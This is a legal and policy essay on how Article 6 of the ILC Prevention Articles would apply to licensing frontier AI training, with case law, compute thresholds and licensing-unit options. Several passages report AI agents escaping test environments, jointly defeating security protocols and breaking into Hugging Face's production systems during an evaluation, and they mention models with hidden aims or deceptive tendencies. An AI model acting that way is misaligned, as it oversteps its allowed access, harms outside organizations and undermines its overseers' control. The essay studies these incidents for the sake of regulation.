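# Prior authorization of frontier AI training under Article 6 of the ILC Prevention Articles

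## What does Article 6 require?

Under Article 6 of the Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities (the Prevention Articles), a State must require operators to get its approval before they start any activity on its territory that could do significant harm in another country. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the United Nations General Assembly created in 1947 to codify and develop international law, completed the nineteen articles in 2001. *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) contains their final wording and the Commission's commentary.

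The articles address a gap in the Commission's work on State responsibility, which began in 1955 and concerns what a State owes after it has broken international law. A nuclear plant or space launch can harm neighbours even when it is lawful and carefully run. Pemmaraju (2023), who became rapporteur (the member who drafts the proposals) in 1997, recounts in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* how the Commission took this up as a separate subject in 1978. Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first rapporteur, wanted rules for regulating dangerous activities without banning them. Agreement took more than twenty years, partly because nobody could settle who should pay when harm happens anyway. The Commission produced a text only after it had separated prevention from payment and finished prevention first.

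The Prevention Articles never became a treaty. The Commission recommended them to the General Assembly, which only took note of them. Lawyers debate how much of the text binds States anyway as custom, meaning law that arises from what States do and accept as law. Pemmaraju considers prior authorization to be custom.

### Which activities the Prevention Articles cover

Article 1 sets four conditions. International law must not already prohibit the activity. The activity must take place, or be planned to take place, in a State's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control. It must involve a risk of significant transboundary harm, and that harm must come through the activity's physical consequences.

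Risk here combines the probability and size of harm. A high probability of significant harm is enough, as is a low probability of disastrous harm, but a very low probability of merely significant harm is not. "Significant" means more than detectable but need not reach "serious" or "substantial". The International Law Commission judges risk objectively, by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so an activity can be covered even if its operator sincerely thinks it is safe. An activity's status can also change. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake, and adds that new scientific knowledge can reveal a weakness nobody had seen. It decided against annexing a list of covered activities, partly because technology changes quickly enough that the list would soon be outdated.

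The condition about physical consequences excludes harm from monetary or socio-economic policy. The Commission gives the example of stockpiling weapons. Stockpiling does not by itself entail that the weapons will be used, so their use in war is not a consequence of it in the required sense. The risk that the stockpile explodes by accident does count. In an earlier version of this passage, the International Law Commission (1998) added that the consequences must not flow from "an intervening policy decision". The final commentary omits those words but keeps the weapons example.

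Whether training an AI model meets this condition is open to dispute. A trained model is a file of numbers, and most of the feared harm would come later, when someone uses the model or it acts. But computation is a physical process, and an engineered pathogen or an attack on a power grid injures people physically, whatever events led to it. The discussion below assumes that some frontier training runs are covered activities.

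### How developers train a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. It is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start close to random, so the network at first produces gibberish. Training adjusts the weights to improve its output.

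Pre-training is the first, general stage of training. The developer feeds the network a vast body of text, and often images or other data, in small pieces called tokens. The network predicts the next token. A program measures the error in the prediction, calculates what small change to each weight would have reduced it, and makes those changes. Thousands of chips repeat this process for weeks or months. The resulting network can continue almost any text and has acquired much knowledge and skill, but it is not yet a dependable assistant.

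In post-training, developers fine-tune that raw model on a narrower set of examples, such as good answers to questions. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Post-training produces most refusals of dangerous requests and much of the model's skill in writing software and carrying out long tasks. Throughout, developers save copies of the weights so they can stop, test the model and resume. Anyone who holds a finished set of weights can also train it further.

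The usual measure of a run's size is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP: single arithmetic steps. For pre-training there is a common rule of thumb:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A model with 500 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, the calculation counts only the weights in use. Developers can estimate this figure before training begins, which makes it attractive to regulators. But two training runs that use the same amount of computation can produce models of quite different ability, depending on the data and methods.

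### The text, clause by clause

Paragraph 1(a), the core of Article 6, obliges the State of origin to require its prior authorization for any covered activity. The State of origin is the State in whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction or control, the activity takes place. The International Law Commission defines authorization as "granting permission by governmental authorities" and leaves the form to each State. A State could use a licence under a special AI statute or a permit from an existing safety regulator, but a public authority must grant the permission before the activity begins.

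The State also cannot simply wait for applications. The Commission reads paragraph 1(a) as obliging it to ascertain whether activities with a possible risk of significant transboundary harm are taking place, and to take an active part in regulating them. Because "possible" is a low threshold, a government that does not know which large training runs are under way in its data centres would struggle to comply with Article 6, whatever conditions it attaches to licences.

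Article 6 requires authorization for certain changes to an activity. Under paragraph 1(b), a major change to an activity already covered by the Prevention Articles needs its own authorization. The Commission has in mind changes that may increase the risk or alter its nature or scope, such as added production capacity. Under paragraph 1(c), an operator also needs authorization for a planned change that may turn a harmless activity into a covered one. The word "major" does not appear in paragraph 1(c), so on its face even a technically small change needs authorization if it brings the activity under the Articles.

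Paragraph 2 extends the authorization requirement to activities already running when a State adopts it. The Commission accepts that operators may need time to obtain authorization. The State must also review any permits it has already issued for these activities.

Under paragraph 3, when there is a failure to conform to "the terms of the authorization", the State must take appropriate action and, where necessary, terminate the authorization. This implies that authorizations have terms, since paragraph 3 would have almost nothing to apply to if they were unconditional. The draft that the International Law Commission (2001) circulated in June of that year used "requirements" instead of "terms". The June commentary also said that the State "may" terminate the authorization, while the final commentary says that it "shall", as appropriate. The change suggests a firmer duty, but "as appropriate"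 leaves the State a good deal of judgment.

Article 6 doesn't set a test for when a State should grant authorization. Under Articles 7 to 9, the State must base its decision on a risk assessment, notify the States likely to suffer harm, and consult them if they ask, but those States have no veto. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) reproduces the whole text.

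### How much care a State must take

Article 6 is part of a broader duty of due diligence under Article 3. The State of origin must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm or, where it cannot fully prevent the harm, minimize the risk. Compliance depends on how the State behaved, so harm alone does not prove a breach.

The International Law Commission explains the standard partly through the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, a dispute between the United States and Britain over warships that British yards had built for the Confederacy. Britain argued that it owed only the care governments ordinarily take in domestic matters. The tribunal objected that this overlooked a government's obligation to amend its laws when they are insufficient. By the same reasoning, a State whose laws give no official the power to stop an AI training run could not excuse its failure to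 act simply by pointing to those laws.

The care a State takes must be proportionate to the hazard. For ultrahazardous activities, where disaster is unlikely but would be grave, the Commission expects a much higher standard in designing policy and much stronger enforcement. Relevant factors include the size of the operation and the materials it uses. What counts as reasonable also changes with time, and a State has to keep up with technological and scientific developments, which is difficult in a field where a testing method can become outdated within a year. The overall standard is the conduct of "a good Government", one with a legal system and enough resources to control and monitor the activity. The Commission expects more of States with developed economies and institutions, so the United States and China, where most frontier training happens, could hardly claim a lower standard.

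A State does not bear the risk of consequences that nobody could foresee, but it must keep looking for activities that carry a foreseeable risk. Due diligence can also call for measures "by way of abundant caution" before the science is certain. The June 2001 draft put a heavier burden of proof on the State of origin than on the States complaining about it, but the Commission left this out of the final commentary. An affected State that objects to an AI licence therefore cannot rely on the commentary to reverse the burden of proof.

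Article 5 requires States to pass the necessary laws, take the necessary administrative steps and set up suitable monitoring, by which the Commission means the kind of inspection that governments usually apply to hazardous activities. States may do this before they approve any activity, or before one exists. Where private companies carry out the activity, the State only has to establish a proper regulatory framework and apply it. The Commission mentions the 1986 accident in which the company Sandoz polluted the Rhine. The Swiss Government acknowledged that it had lacked due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry.

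### Where the rule came from

The Commission's commentary on Article 6 relies on two cases. *Trail Smelter* was an arbitration between the United States and Canada about a metal smelter in British Columbia whose fumes damaged land in Washington State. The tribunal held in 1941 that Canada had a duty to ensure that the smelter's conduct conformed to Canada's international obligations, and that the smelter "shall be required to refrain" from causing fume damage across the border. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), after mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that a State must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other States.

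Neither *Trail Smelter* nor *Corfu Channel* was about a permit. The smelter had been running for decades, and Albania was at fault because it knew of the minefield and gave no warning. The Commission calls paragraph 1(a) "compatible" with *Trail Smelter* but does not claim that the tribunal laid down a licensing rule. The cases support duties to control private operators and not to tolerate known dangers. The Commission gives effect to both duties by requiring prior authorization.

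The word "knowingly" in *Corfu Channel* caused difficulty in the drafting because a State might host a dangerous plant and know very little about it. Pemmaraju recalls that developing countries had Bhopal in mind, where a chemical plant controlled by an American company caused a catastrophe in India. A proposal in 1989 would have bound a State only if it knew, or had the means of knowing, about the activity. A revised version presumed that the State knew unless there was evidence to the contrary, but this did not satisfy the developing countries either. The commentary in the International Law Commission's *International Liability for Injurious Consequences of Acts Not Prohibited by International Law* (1994) kept a similar presumption, under which a State that requires prior authorization may be presumed to know about covered activities on its territory. By 1998 the commentary on authorization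 no longer included the presumption, but it kept the duty to ascertain. That seems fairer to a State that looks hard and misses something, though it does not help a State that never looked.

The rule itself changed less. In 1994 prior authorization was Article 11, which was two sentences long, and a separate article covered pre-existing activities. The second sentence of Article 11 applied only to a "major change" that might bring an activity into scope. In 1998 the International Law Commission merged the two articles, dropped "major" from that sentence and added the paragraph on failure to conform to an authorization. The 2001 version split the opening paragraph into subparagraphs (a), (b) and (c) and added the duty to review permits already issued.

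### What courts have said since

Pemmaraju lists prior authorization, based on a risk assessment, among the parts of prevention law that courts have confirmed. The cases he describes support the assessment requirement more strongly than the authorization requirement. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the ICJ faulted Uruguay for authorizing the mills without first informing and engaging Argentina, as a treaty between them required. In 2015 the same court found that Costa Rica should have carried out an environmental impact assessment before building a road along the San Juan River. Neither judgment depended on whether a State must have a permit system.

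Courts have been clearer about private operators. In a 2011 advisory opinion, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that a State sponsoring a company to explore the deep ocean floor must take all appropriate measures to prevent damage by that company, even where the evidence is insufficient, so long as there are plausible indications of risk. A State that has taken these measures is not liable for what the company does. The opinion concerned a treaty regime in which an international authority issues the licences, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

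Human rights courts have come closest to requiring a licence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), in which the European Court of Human Rights said the right to life requires States to regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights similarly held in its 2017 advisory opinion on the environment, OC-23/17, that States must regulate, supervise and monitor activities under their jurisdiction that could cause significant environmental damage, and that they can be responsible for harm to people beyond their borders.

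The ICJ applied the same reasoning to private emitters in its climate change opinion of July 2025. The Court said that a State may be responsible if it fails to exercise due diligence by not taking the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit emissions from private actors under its jurisdiction. As with Switzerland and Sandoz, the State is responsible for its own omission. The opinion is strong authority for a duty to regulate companies, but it does not prescribe a method. A State could regulate emissions through taxes or standards without requiring anyone to apply for permission.

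### Who has applied this law to AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law obliges States to regulate AI development now, but they base this duty on the precautionary principle and the right to life rather than on Article 6. Experts disagree about whether advanced AI could end humanity, but Druzin and colleagues argue that under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction when the possible damage is irreversible. They treat the principle as part of general international law, not just environmental law. They also rely on the right to life, which obliges States to guard against foreseeable threats from private actors as well as from their own officials.

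The argument is weakest on precaution. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a scholar who thinks the principle is confined to the environment and a World Trade Organization panel that in 2006 could find no authoritative ruling making it general law. To the objection that AI's benefits are concrete and its existential dangers speculative, they reply that even Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of strong precaution, accepts it for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. That answers the policy objection better than it answers the doubt about the principle's legal status. Their closest proposal to licensing is that States should not authorize AI products for the market until developers understand the possible harms. This would shift the burden of proof to the developer, a reading of precaution that they concede lacks sufficient international support. It would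 also apply after the model has been trained. They leave the form of regulation to others and do not build on the Prevention Articles.

In *'Handle with Care'*, Coco and Dias (2024) treat due diligence as a standard of conduct found in many separate obligations, including the *Corfu Channel* principle, the rule against transboundary harm, human rights law and the law of armed conflict. From these they derive duties of care in the design, development and deployment of AI, and they propose impact assessments, testing, continued oversight, human involvement and regulation. They cite the Commission's commentary on Article 3 to support the point that international obligations apply to new technologies as they emerge. Their chapter is about due diligence in general and does not interpret Article 6.

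Coco and Dias rely on the *Corfu Channel* principle, which has the advantage of protecting other States' rights whether or not the harm is physical. They apply it to election disinformation spread through recommendation algorithms, which would be hard to bring under Article 1 because that article covers only harm caused through physical consequences. But the duty is vaguer than the one in Article 6, and a State might discharge it without issuing a licence.

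## Which activity would need the licence?

Article 6 requires permission for an "activity", but the Prevention Articles do not define the word. This hardly matters for a chemical works, because the plant, the process and the company that runs them usually share one site. It matters more for frontier AI, where a government could license a single training run, a model from its first training to its retirement, a developer's whole research programme, or the data centre that houses the chips. The choice determines who has to apply, when they apply, and what an inspector may ask to see.

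The International Law Commission's examples do not settle which activity would need the licence. A reservoir, or a factory that adds production capacity, operates for years, which suggests licensing a long-lived unit such as a company or a data centre. But the text does not exclude a time-limited project, such as a space launch.

A State also needs a trigger, a test that determines which runs, models or companies need the licence. The test is usually an amount of computation. The trigger need not match the unit being licensed. For example, a law could require a licence for a whole company once it plans one very large run.

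### Why release is too late

Governments agree most readily on testing models before public release, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Requiring the licence at the same point would be convenient, but it would miss dangers that arise earlier. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

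The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems (Nealon, *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue*). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its products lack adequate safeguards (Holtzclaw 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*).

A release licence would not have covered the break-in, because it would have governed what OpenAI offered to customers and no customer was involved. The break-in would probably not count as significant transboundary harm under Article 1, which requires physical consequences. It still matters because it happened during a test, when agents got out and into another organization's live systems. Next time, those systems could belong to a hospital or power company abroad.

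California has since moved towards earlier oversight. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites agents working alone and together to defeat AI companies' security protocols. The review that followed in November recommended independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the recommendations and mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments.

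*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes several ways besides escape from a test that harm could occur before a model's release. A foreign adversary could steal a powerful algorithmic secret from a careless developer. A developer could use an unreleased model internally, for instance to trade on financial markets. It could also let a model with hidden bad aims build its successors or monitor the developer's security. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous tendencies such as deception, if they arise, will probably arise during training, when they are also hardest to detect.

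If training and testing are part of the covered activity, a decision made at release is not "prior" authorization. A version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) timed the decision better, requiring developers to determine before training began whether they could make a "positive safety determination" about the model. Under Article 6, however, the developer could not make that judgment alone, because a public authority has to grant permission. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

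### A licence for each training run

The narrowest option is to license each training run. The developer would apply before training starts, and the regulator would set conditions on the run's size, its security and the tests done during it. A run fits the word "prior" better than any other unit because the developer and the regulator can know its start date and planned size in advance.

Read literally, a licence for training covers only the computation that sets or changes a model's weights. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, so such a licence would not have covered it unless its conditions extended to testing. The conditions would have to extend to internal use as well.

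The size of a training run also predicts what a model can do less well than it used to. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. Such models also perform better after training when they get more computing power and time to think about each question.

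Ball and Ramakrishnan asked in 2025 whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computation to train. The question is practical because agents have already worked together to defeat developers' security protocols, as the State of California notes.

The law would also have to define where a run begins and ends. Runs fail and restart from a saved copy, and developers use one model to generate training data for the next. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a regulator should count that extra computation, and think the answers will be hard to write into law. A developer could also split its work into several runs and keep each below the legal threshold. The obvious fix is to license all the computation planned for one model as a single project, however many runs it takes, which comes close to licensing the model itself.

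### A licence for the model through its life

A model licence would begin before training and continue through testing, internal use, release and later changes. It would have covered the Hugging Face evaluation without a special clause. It also fits Article 6(1)(b), which deals with major changes to an activity already authorized. Strictly speaking, a model is a file and Article 6 governs activities, so the permit would be for making, holding and operating the model.

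The difficulty is deciding what counts as one model, because developers build new systems by fine-tuning existing models, combining them and connecting them to other software. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a strict definition would require paperwork for every small adjustment, while a loose one could miss the changes that matter. They consider medicines an easier case because what a manufacturer does after shipping a drug does not usually make it riskier. An AI system can become riskier overnight if the developer's security fails.

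Some dangers also arise only when models are combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. An official who reviewed each model separately might approve both, although the combination could be dangerous.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify them, and the developer can no longer ensure that every copy meets the licence's conditions. The developer's licence effectively stops governing the model at that point, so the regulator has to decide in the licence itself whether the developer may publish the weights.

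### A licence for the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They don't say whether such companies should need a licence. Their framework is compatible with anything from disclosure duties to supervision like that of nuclear plants, which need an operating licence for each site and are continuously inspected.

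Supporters of a company-wide regime compare AI developers to banks. Financial products change quickly, and one failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky, so American law largely regulates the bank itself. A company-wide regime could cover all of a developer's models together, as well as problems that are not properties of any model, such as theft of algorithms, sabotage by staff and the quiet closure of an internal safety committee. Legislators would also have to revise the trigger less often, because the list of frontier companies changes much more slowly than the list of models.

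The regime would also largely avoid the question of what counts as a new model, because a developer would report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in whatever it was training, storing or deploying.

Ball and Ramakrishnan respond to the objection that companies could split their spending among subsidiaries. They argue that banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and that this evasion would be easy to spot with so few developers at the frontier. They admit they have less of an answer for dangerous systems built by companies behind the frontier.

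That gap is serious under Article 6, which covers any activity with the required risk, regardless of how much the operator spends. Suppose a chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. Salaries, failed experiments and data would add a good deal, but a company could do such a run while spending far less than $1 billion a year. A State could use several criteria at once to decide which companies to cover. In the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, the criteria include a valuation above $10 billion, $500 million in annual research spending, more than 500 AI staff and a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Singer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify* that which companies to cover is also one of the first choices California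 faces in applying its existing frontier AI law.

Even for the largest developers, a company licence needs to be combined with a rule for each dangerous run. The State must base its permission on a risk assessment, and an assessment of a company in 2026 provides little information about a run the company designs in 2028. If one licence covered everything the company might later do, the State would no longer be deciding whether to permit any particular risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a company regime has to address many of the same issues as a model regime. Under their proposal, a covered developer might also have to disclose, between its regular reports, any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm, including the use of a new form of training. Requiring permission for these decisions, rather than disclosure, would create a run-by-run rule.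 Someone would still have to decide which decisions are major, and the developer has an interest in calling its own decisions minor.

### A licence for the data centre

A data centre is the most familiar thing to license. It has an address and an owner, and it stands in some State's territory, so the jurisdictional wording of Article 1 is easy to apply. Licensing data centres would also help a government find out which large training runs are under way, as the Commission expects States to do.

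Most of the work in a data centre is harmless, and the risk depends on what each tenant does with the chips. The owner may not know what a tenant is training. A permit for the building that left tenants free to start any training run would not control that risk. Developers also rent capacity in several countries. If an American company trains a model in a foreign data centre, the training takes place on the host State's territory, but the United States may have jurisdiction over the company. The host's permit for the building would not relieve the United States of whatever duty it has to regulate the company's conduct.

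American legislation has mostly not regulated this layer. SB 1047 placed duties on compute providers and auditors as well as developers, but the later state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, bind only developers, as CSIS notes in *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Data-centre controls also work only if dangerous training needs a lot of hardware. The pseudonymous writer backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that this is ceasing to be true. Proposals for international agreements often assume that governments can monitor every cluster large enough for dangerous training. If frontier models need less computation than people thought, the dangerous clusters are smaller and more numerous.

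### Where to set the compute threshold

Whatever unit a State chooses, the State needs a trigger for the licence, and existing laws mostly use training computation. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and adds a test of company size. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments raised the revenue figure for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million and removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill.

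GCSP's commentary describes a band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP as a possible international reference. The band comes from the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, and the United States and China have not agreed to it. But according to GCSP, a Chinese standards framework has a special tier near 10²⁶ FLOP, and a bipartisan discussion draft in the US Congress aims for a comparable threshold. South Korea's AI law also uses roughly 10²⁶ FLOP as a reference point.

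The difference between these thresholds is large in practice. A run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the earlier example, would meet the EU's presumption but not California's threshold or any threshold in the international band.

None of these numbers marks a point at which models become dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that no finding in machine learning shows that models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP are especially likely to cause catastrophe. SB 1047 used that figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

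On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some took considerably less. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms, and that he expects faster progress as AI does more of the research on them. He also said that relying on the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

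When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the 10²⁶ threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers' models. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. Developers usually keep training figures secret, so outsiders can't easily check that comparison.

According to backslashN, McCandlish's figure includes post-training, so Anthropic did not get below 10²⁶ by leaving out reinforcement learning. But the statement covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that the largest Claude models may still exceed 10²⁶. EconoTimes reports in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts leading models near 10²⁷. So a threshold of 10²⁶ may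 well cover the biggest models of 2026, but it would still miss others that advanced the frontier, and a threshold of 10²⁷ would miss more.

Whether an activity is covered by Article 6 depends on its risk, not on the threshold in a national statute. A State that licenses some harmless runs therefore does more than it must, but one that sets the threshold too high and lets a covered run start without permission fails to do what paragraph 1(a) requires. There are fair policy objections to licensing broadly. Sacks argues that a 10²⁵ threshold would burden smaller developers and favour rich ones. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) similarly warns that a broad definition subjects relatively benign models to unnecessary regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that regulators have little expertise to spare.

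This favours the lower threshold, with quick approval for runs that turn out to carry little risk. It also means the regulator needs the power to require a licence for particular runs below that threshold. Limiting the 10²⁵ rule to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, would answer much of Sacks's objection, but the licensing system would then need another way to cover dangerous runs by small companies.

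Other measures of a model also have problems as licensing triggers. The Strategic Foresight Group would pair its band with demonstrated capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. A developer can demonstrate those only after training, which is too late for a rule that requires a licence beforehand. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that capability triggers would reward developers for not testing their models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well the raw model predicts text. Unlike a FLOP count, pretraining loss would reflect better algorithms. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, where models learn to write code and solve science problems. Pretraining loss could help a regulator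 decide when to pause a run, but it would work poorly as the only test of who needs a licence.

### Combining the units

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes separate licences for three activities. A developer would need a training licence for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and would have to submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including shutdown procedures. Cloud providers and data centres able to perform more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need an application licence, which would be approved automatically if the application did not significantly increase the model's capabilities.

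The compute line is so low that roughly a hundred advanced AI chips from 2023, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations per second, would be enough to require a licence. At full speed, a data centre exactly on the line would take 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years, to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and twelve working together would take about 100 days. The low line makes it harder to hide a large run by spreading it across small sites, but it would also cover many operators who could not realistically complete such a run alone.

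Together the three licences cover the start of training, the hardware and many later modifications. They cover less of what a developer does with its own model between training and release. ControlAI partly fills that gap with prohibitions that apply even below the thresholds, including one on systems that can escape their designated environment. The Hugging Face agents would presumably have broken that prohibition. However, a prohibition lets the regulator punish an escape, while a licence lets it inspect the test environment first. ControlAI would also ban AI systems from improving other AI systems, which goes well beyond the prior permission that Article 6 calls for.

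The most workable activity to license under Article 6 is the project to build a particular model. The project would include all planned training, testing and internal use by the developer, who would need permission before the first training run. The company would hold the licence and have continuing duties on security and staff. Data centres would report large computing jobs so that the regulator could find training runs for which nobody had sought a licence. A government could put all this in one licence or several, as long as no covered run starts without permission.

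| Unit | What the licence would cover | What it would miss | Fit with Article 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single training run | The planned computation, its security and the tests written into its conditions | Evaluation and internal use, unless the conditions include them; work split into smaller runs | Close fit with "prior", since a run has a start date and a planned size |
| Model through its life | Training, testing, internal use, release and later changes | Dangers from several models together; company security; copies of open weights | Good fit with the rule on major changes, but hard to say when a model is new |
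| Developer's research programme | Security, staff, internal governance and all the company's models together | Dangerous runs by companies below the spending line | Acceptable only if each dangerous new run also needs permission |
| Data centre | Hardware, location and the identity of customers | What each customer trains, and how the resulting model behaves elsewhere | Clear territorial link, but approves the building and not the risky work; useful for finding runs |

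## What must a State decide before training starts?

Before a State lets a developer start training a covered model, it must assess how the project could harm people in other countries. Article 7 of the Prevention Articles requires the State to base its decision on "an assessment of the possible transboundary harm caused by that activity". A study of the model's effects on only the developer's customers or the State's own citizens would not be enough.

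### What the assessment must do

The International Law Commission leaves most of the detail to each State, including what the assessment covers and who carries it out. Operators normally do the assessment themselves under government guidelines, so an AI developer could assess its own training run. But the Commission presumes that the State will name a government or private authority to evaluate the result, and will accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. A government that hired a testing company to review an application would therefore be responsible if the review was careless.

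The Commission insists that the assessment connect the risk to the harm it could lead to, and that it cover effects on people, property and the environment abroad. The assessment also has to be clear enough for foreign officials to use, because the State of origin must send it to the States likely to suffer the harm.

In *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the International Court of Justice held that general international law requires a State to carry out an assessment where a proposed industrial activity risks significant harm across a border. This duty applies at least to environmental harm. The assessment must come before the project, and monitoring must continue through the project's life where necessary. The Court left the content of the assessment to each State, which must consider the project's size, nature and likely harm.

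Uruguay had argued that no State needs to assess "remote or purely speculative risks", a phrase the judges neither adopted nor rejected. An AI developer could make the same argument about a model escaping human control. Calling the risk remote would not help the developer much, because the Prevention Articles cover a low probability of disastrous harm. The claim that the risk is speculative is harder to answer while experts disagree, although each documented escape from a test environment weakens it.

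The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 16 December 2015* held that a State must find out whether an activity carries a risk of significant harm abroad and, if so, complete a full assessment before work starts. The case concerned a road that Costa Rica began building around the end of 2010. It ran for 108 kilometres beside Nicaragua's San Juan River, and about half of that stretch lay within 100 metres of the bank. Costa Rica said it had made a preliminary assessment but produced no evidence of one. Its later studies did not count because they described damage the road had already done. A regulator that let training start and asked for its first safety report on the finished model would also be assessing the risk too late.

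Costa Rica also pleaded an emergency. The judges held that an exemption in its own law could not affect its international duty. They also found that it had not shown a real emergency, since the road would take years to finish and the emergency decree came after work had begun. They left open whether a genuine emergency could excuse a State. A government that skipped the assessment to stay ahead of a rival's AI programme might try this argument, but the judgment offers little support for it.

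The judgment also extended the duty beyond industrial plants to any proposed activity that may have a significant adverse impact across a border. But both cases concerned the environment, and most of the feared harm from AI is to people and property. For harm of that kind, a State has to rely on Article 7 itself.

In the same judgment, the judges found that Nicaragua did not owe a full assessment for dredging the river, because the dredging posed no risk of significant harm. Nicaragua had dredged after a 2006 study concluded that the work would not significantly affect the flow of a Costa Rican river, and experts for both countries later agreed. For AI, this supports a quick screening of every run above a low compute threshold, followed by a full assessment only where the screening gives reason for concern.

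### When the State may grant permission

Like Article 6, Article 7 sets no test for granting permission. The BBNJ Agreement, a treaty on the biodiversity of the high seas, does contain one. It took effect on 17 January 2026 with 83 parties, according to SDG Knowledge Hub's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force* (2026).

Under Article 34 of the BBNJ Agreement, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2023 BBNJ Agreement* (2023), a State may authorize an activity only after determining that it has made "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that the activity can go ahead consistently with preventing significant harm to the marine environment. The State takes safeguards into account, so strong precautions could make an otherwise unacceptable project acceptable. The State must include any conditions in its decision and publish the decision.

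The BBNJ Agreement doesn't apply to AI, but legislators could borrow from it. It requires a State to screen any activity whose effects are "unknown or poorly understood". Under the same rule for AI, a developer could not avoid scrutiny by saying that nobody knows what the model will do. The State must also review its decision if significant harm appears that was not foreseen in the assessment. Companies may remove confidential information from public documents, but the documents must show where they removed it.

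Under an "all reasonable efforts" standard, a State could try hard, remain unsure whether a project was safe and still permit it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a stricter standard. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval for particular runs, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Regulators would allow a run only if they were assured that its risks were low enough.

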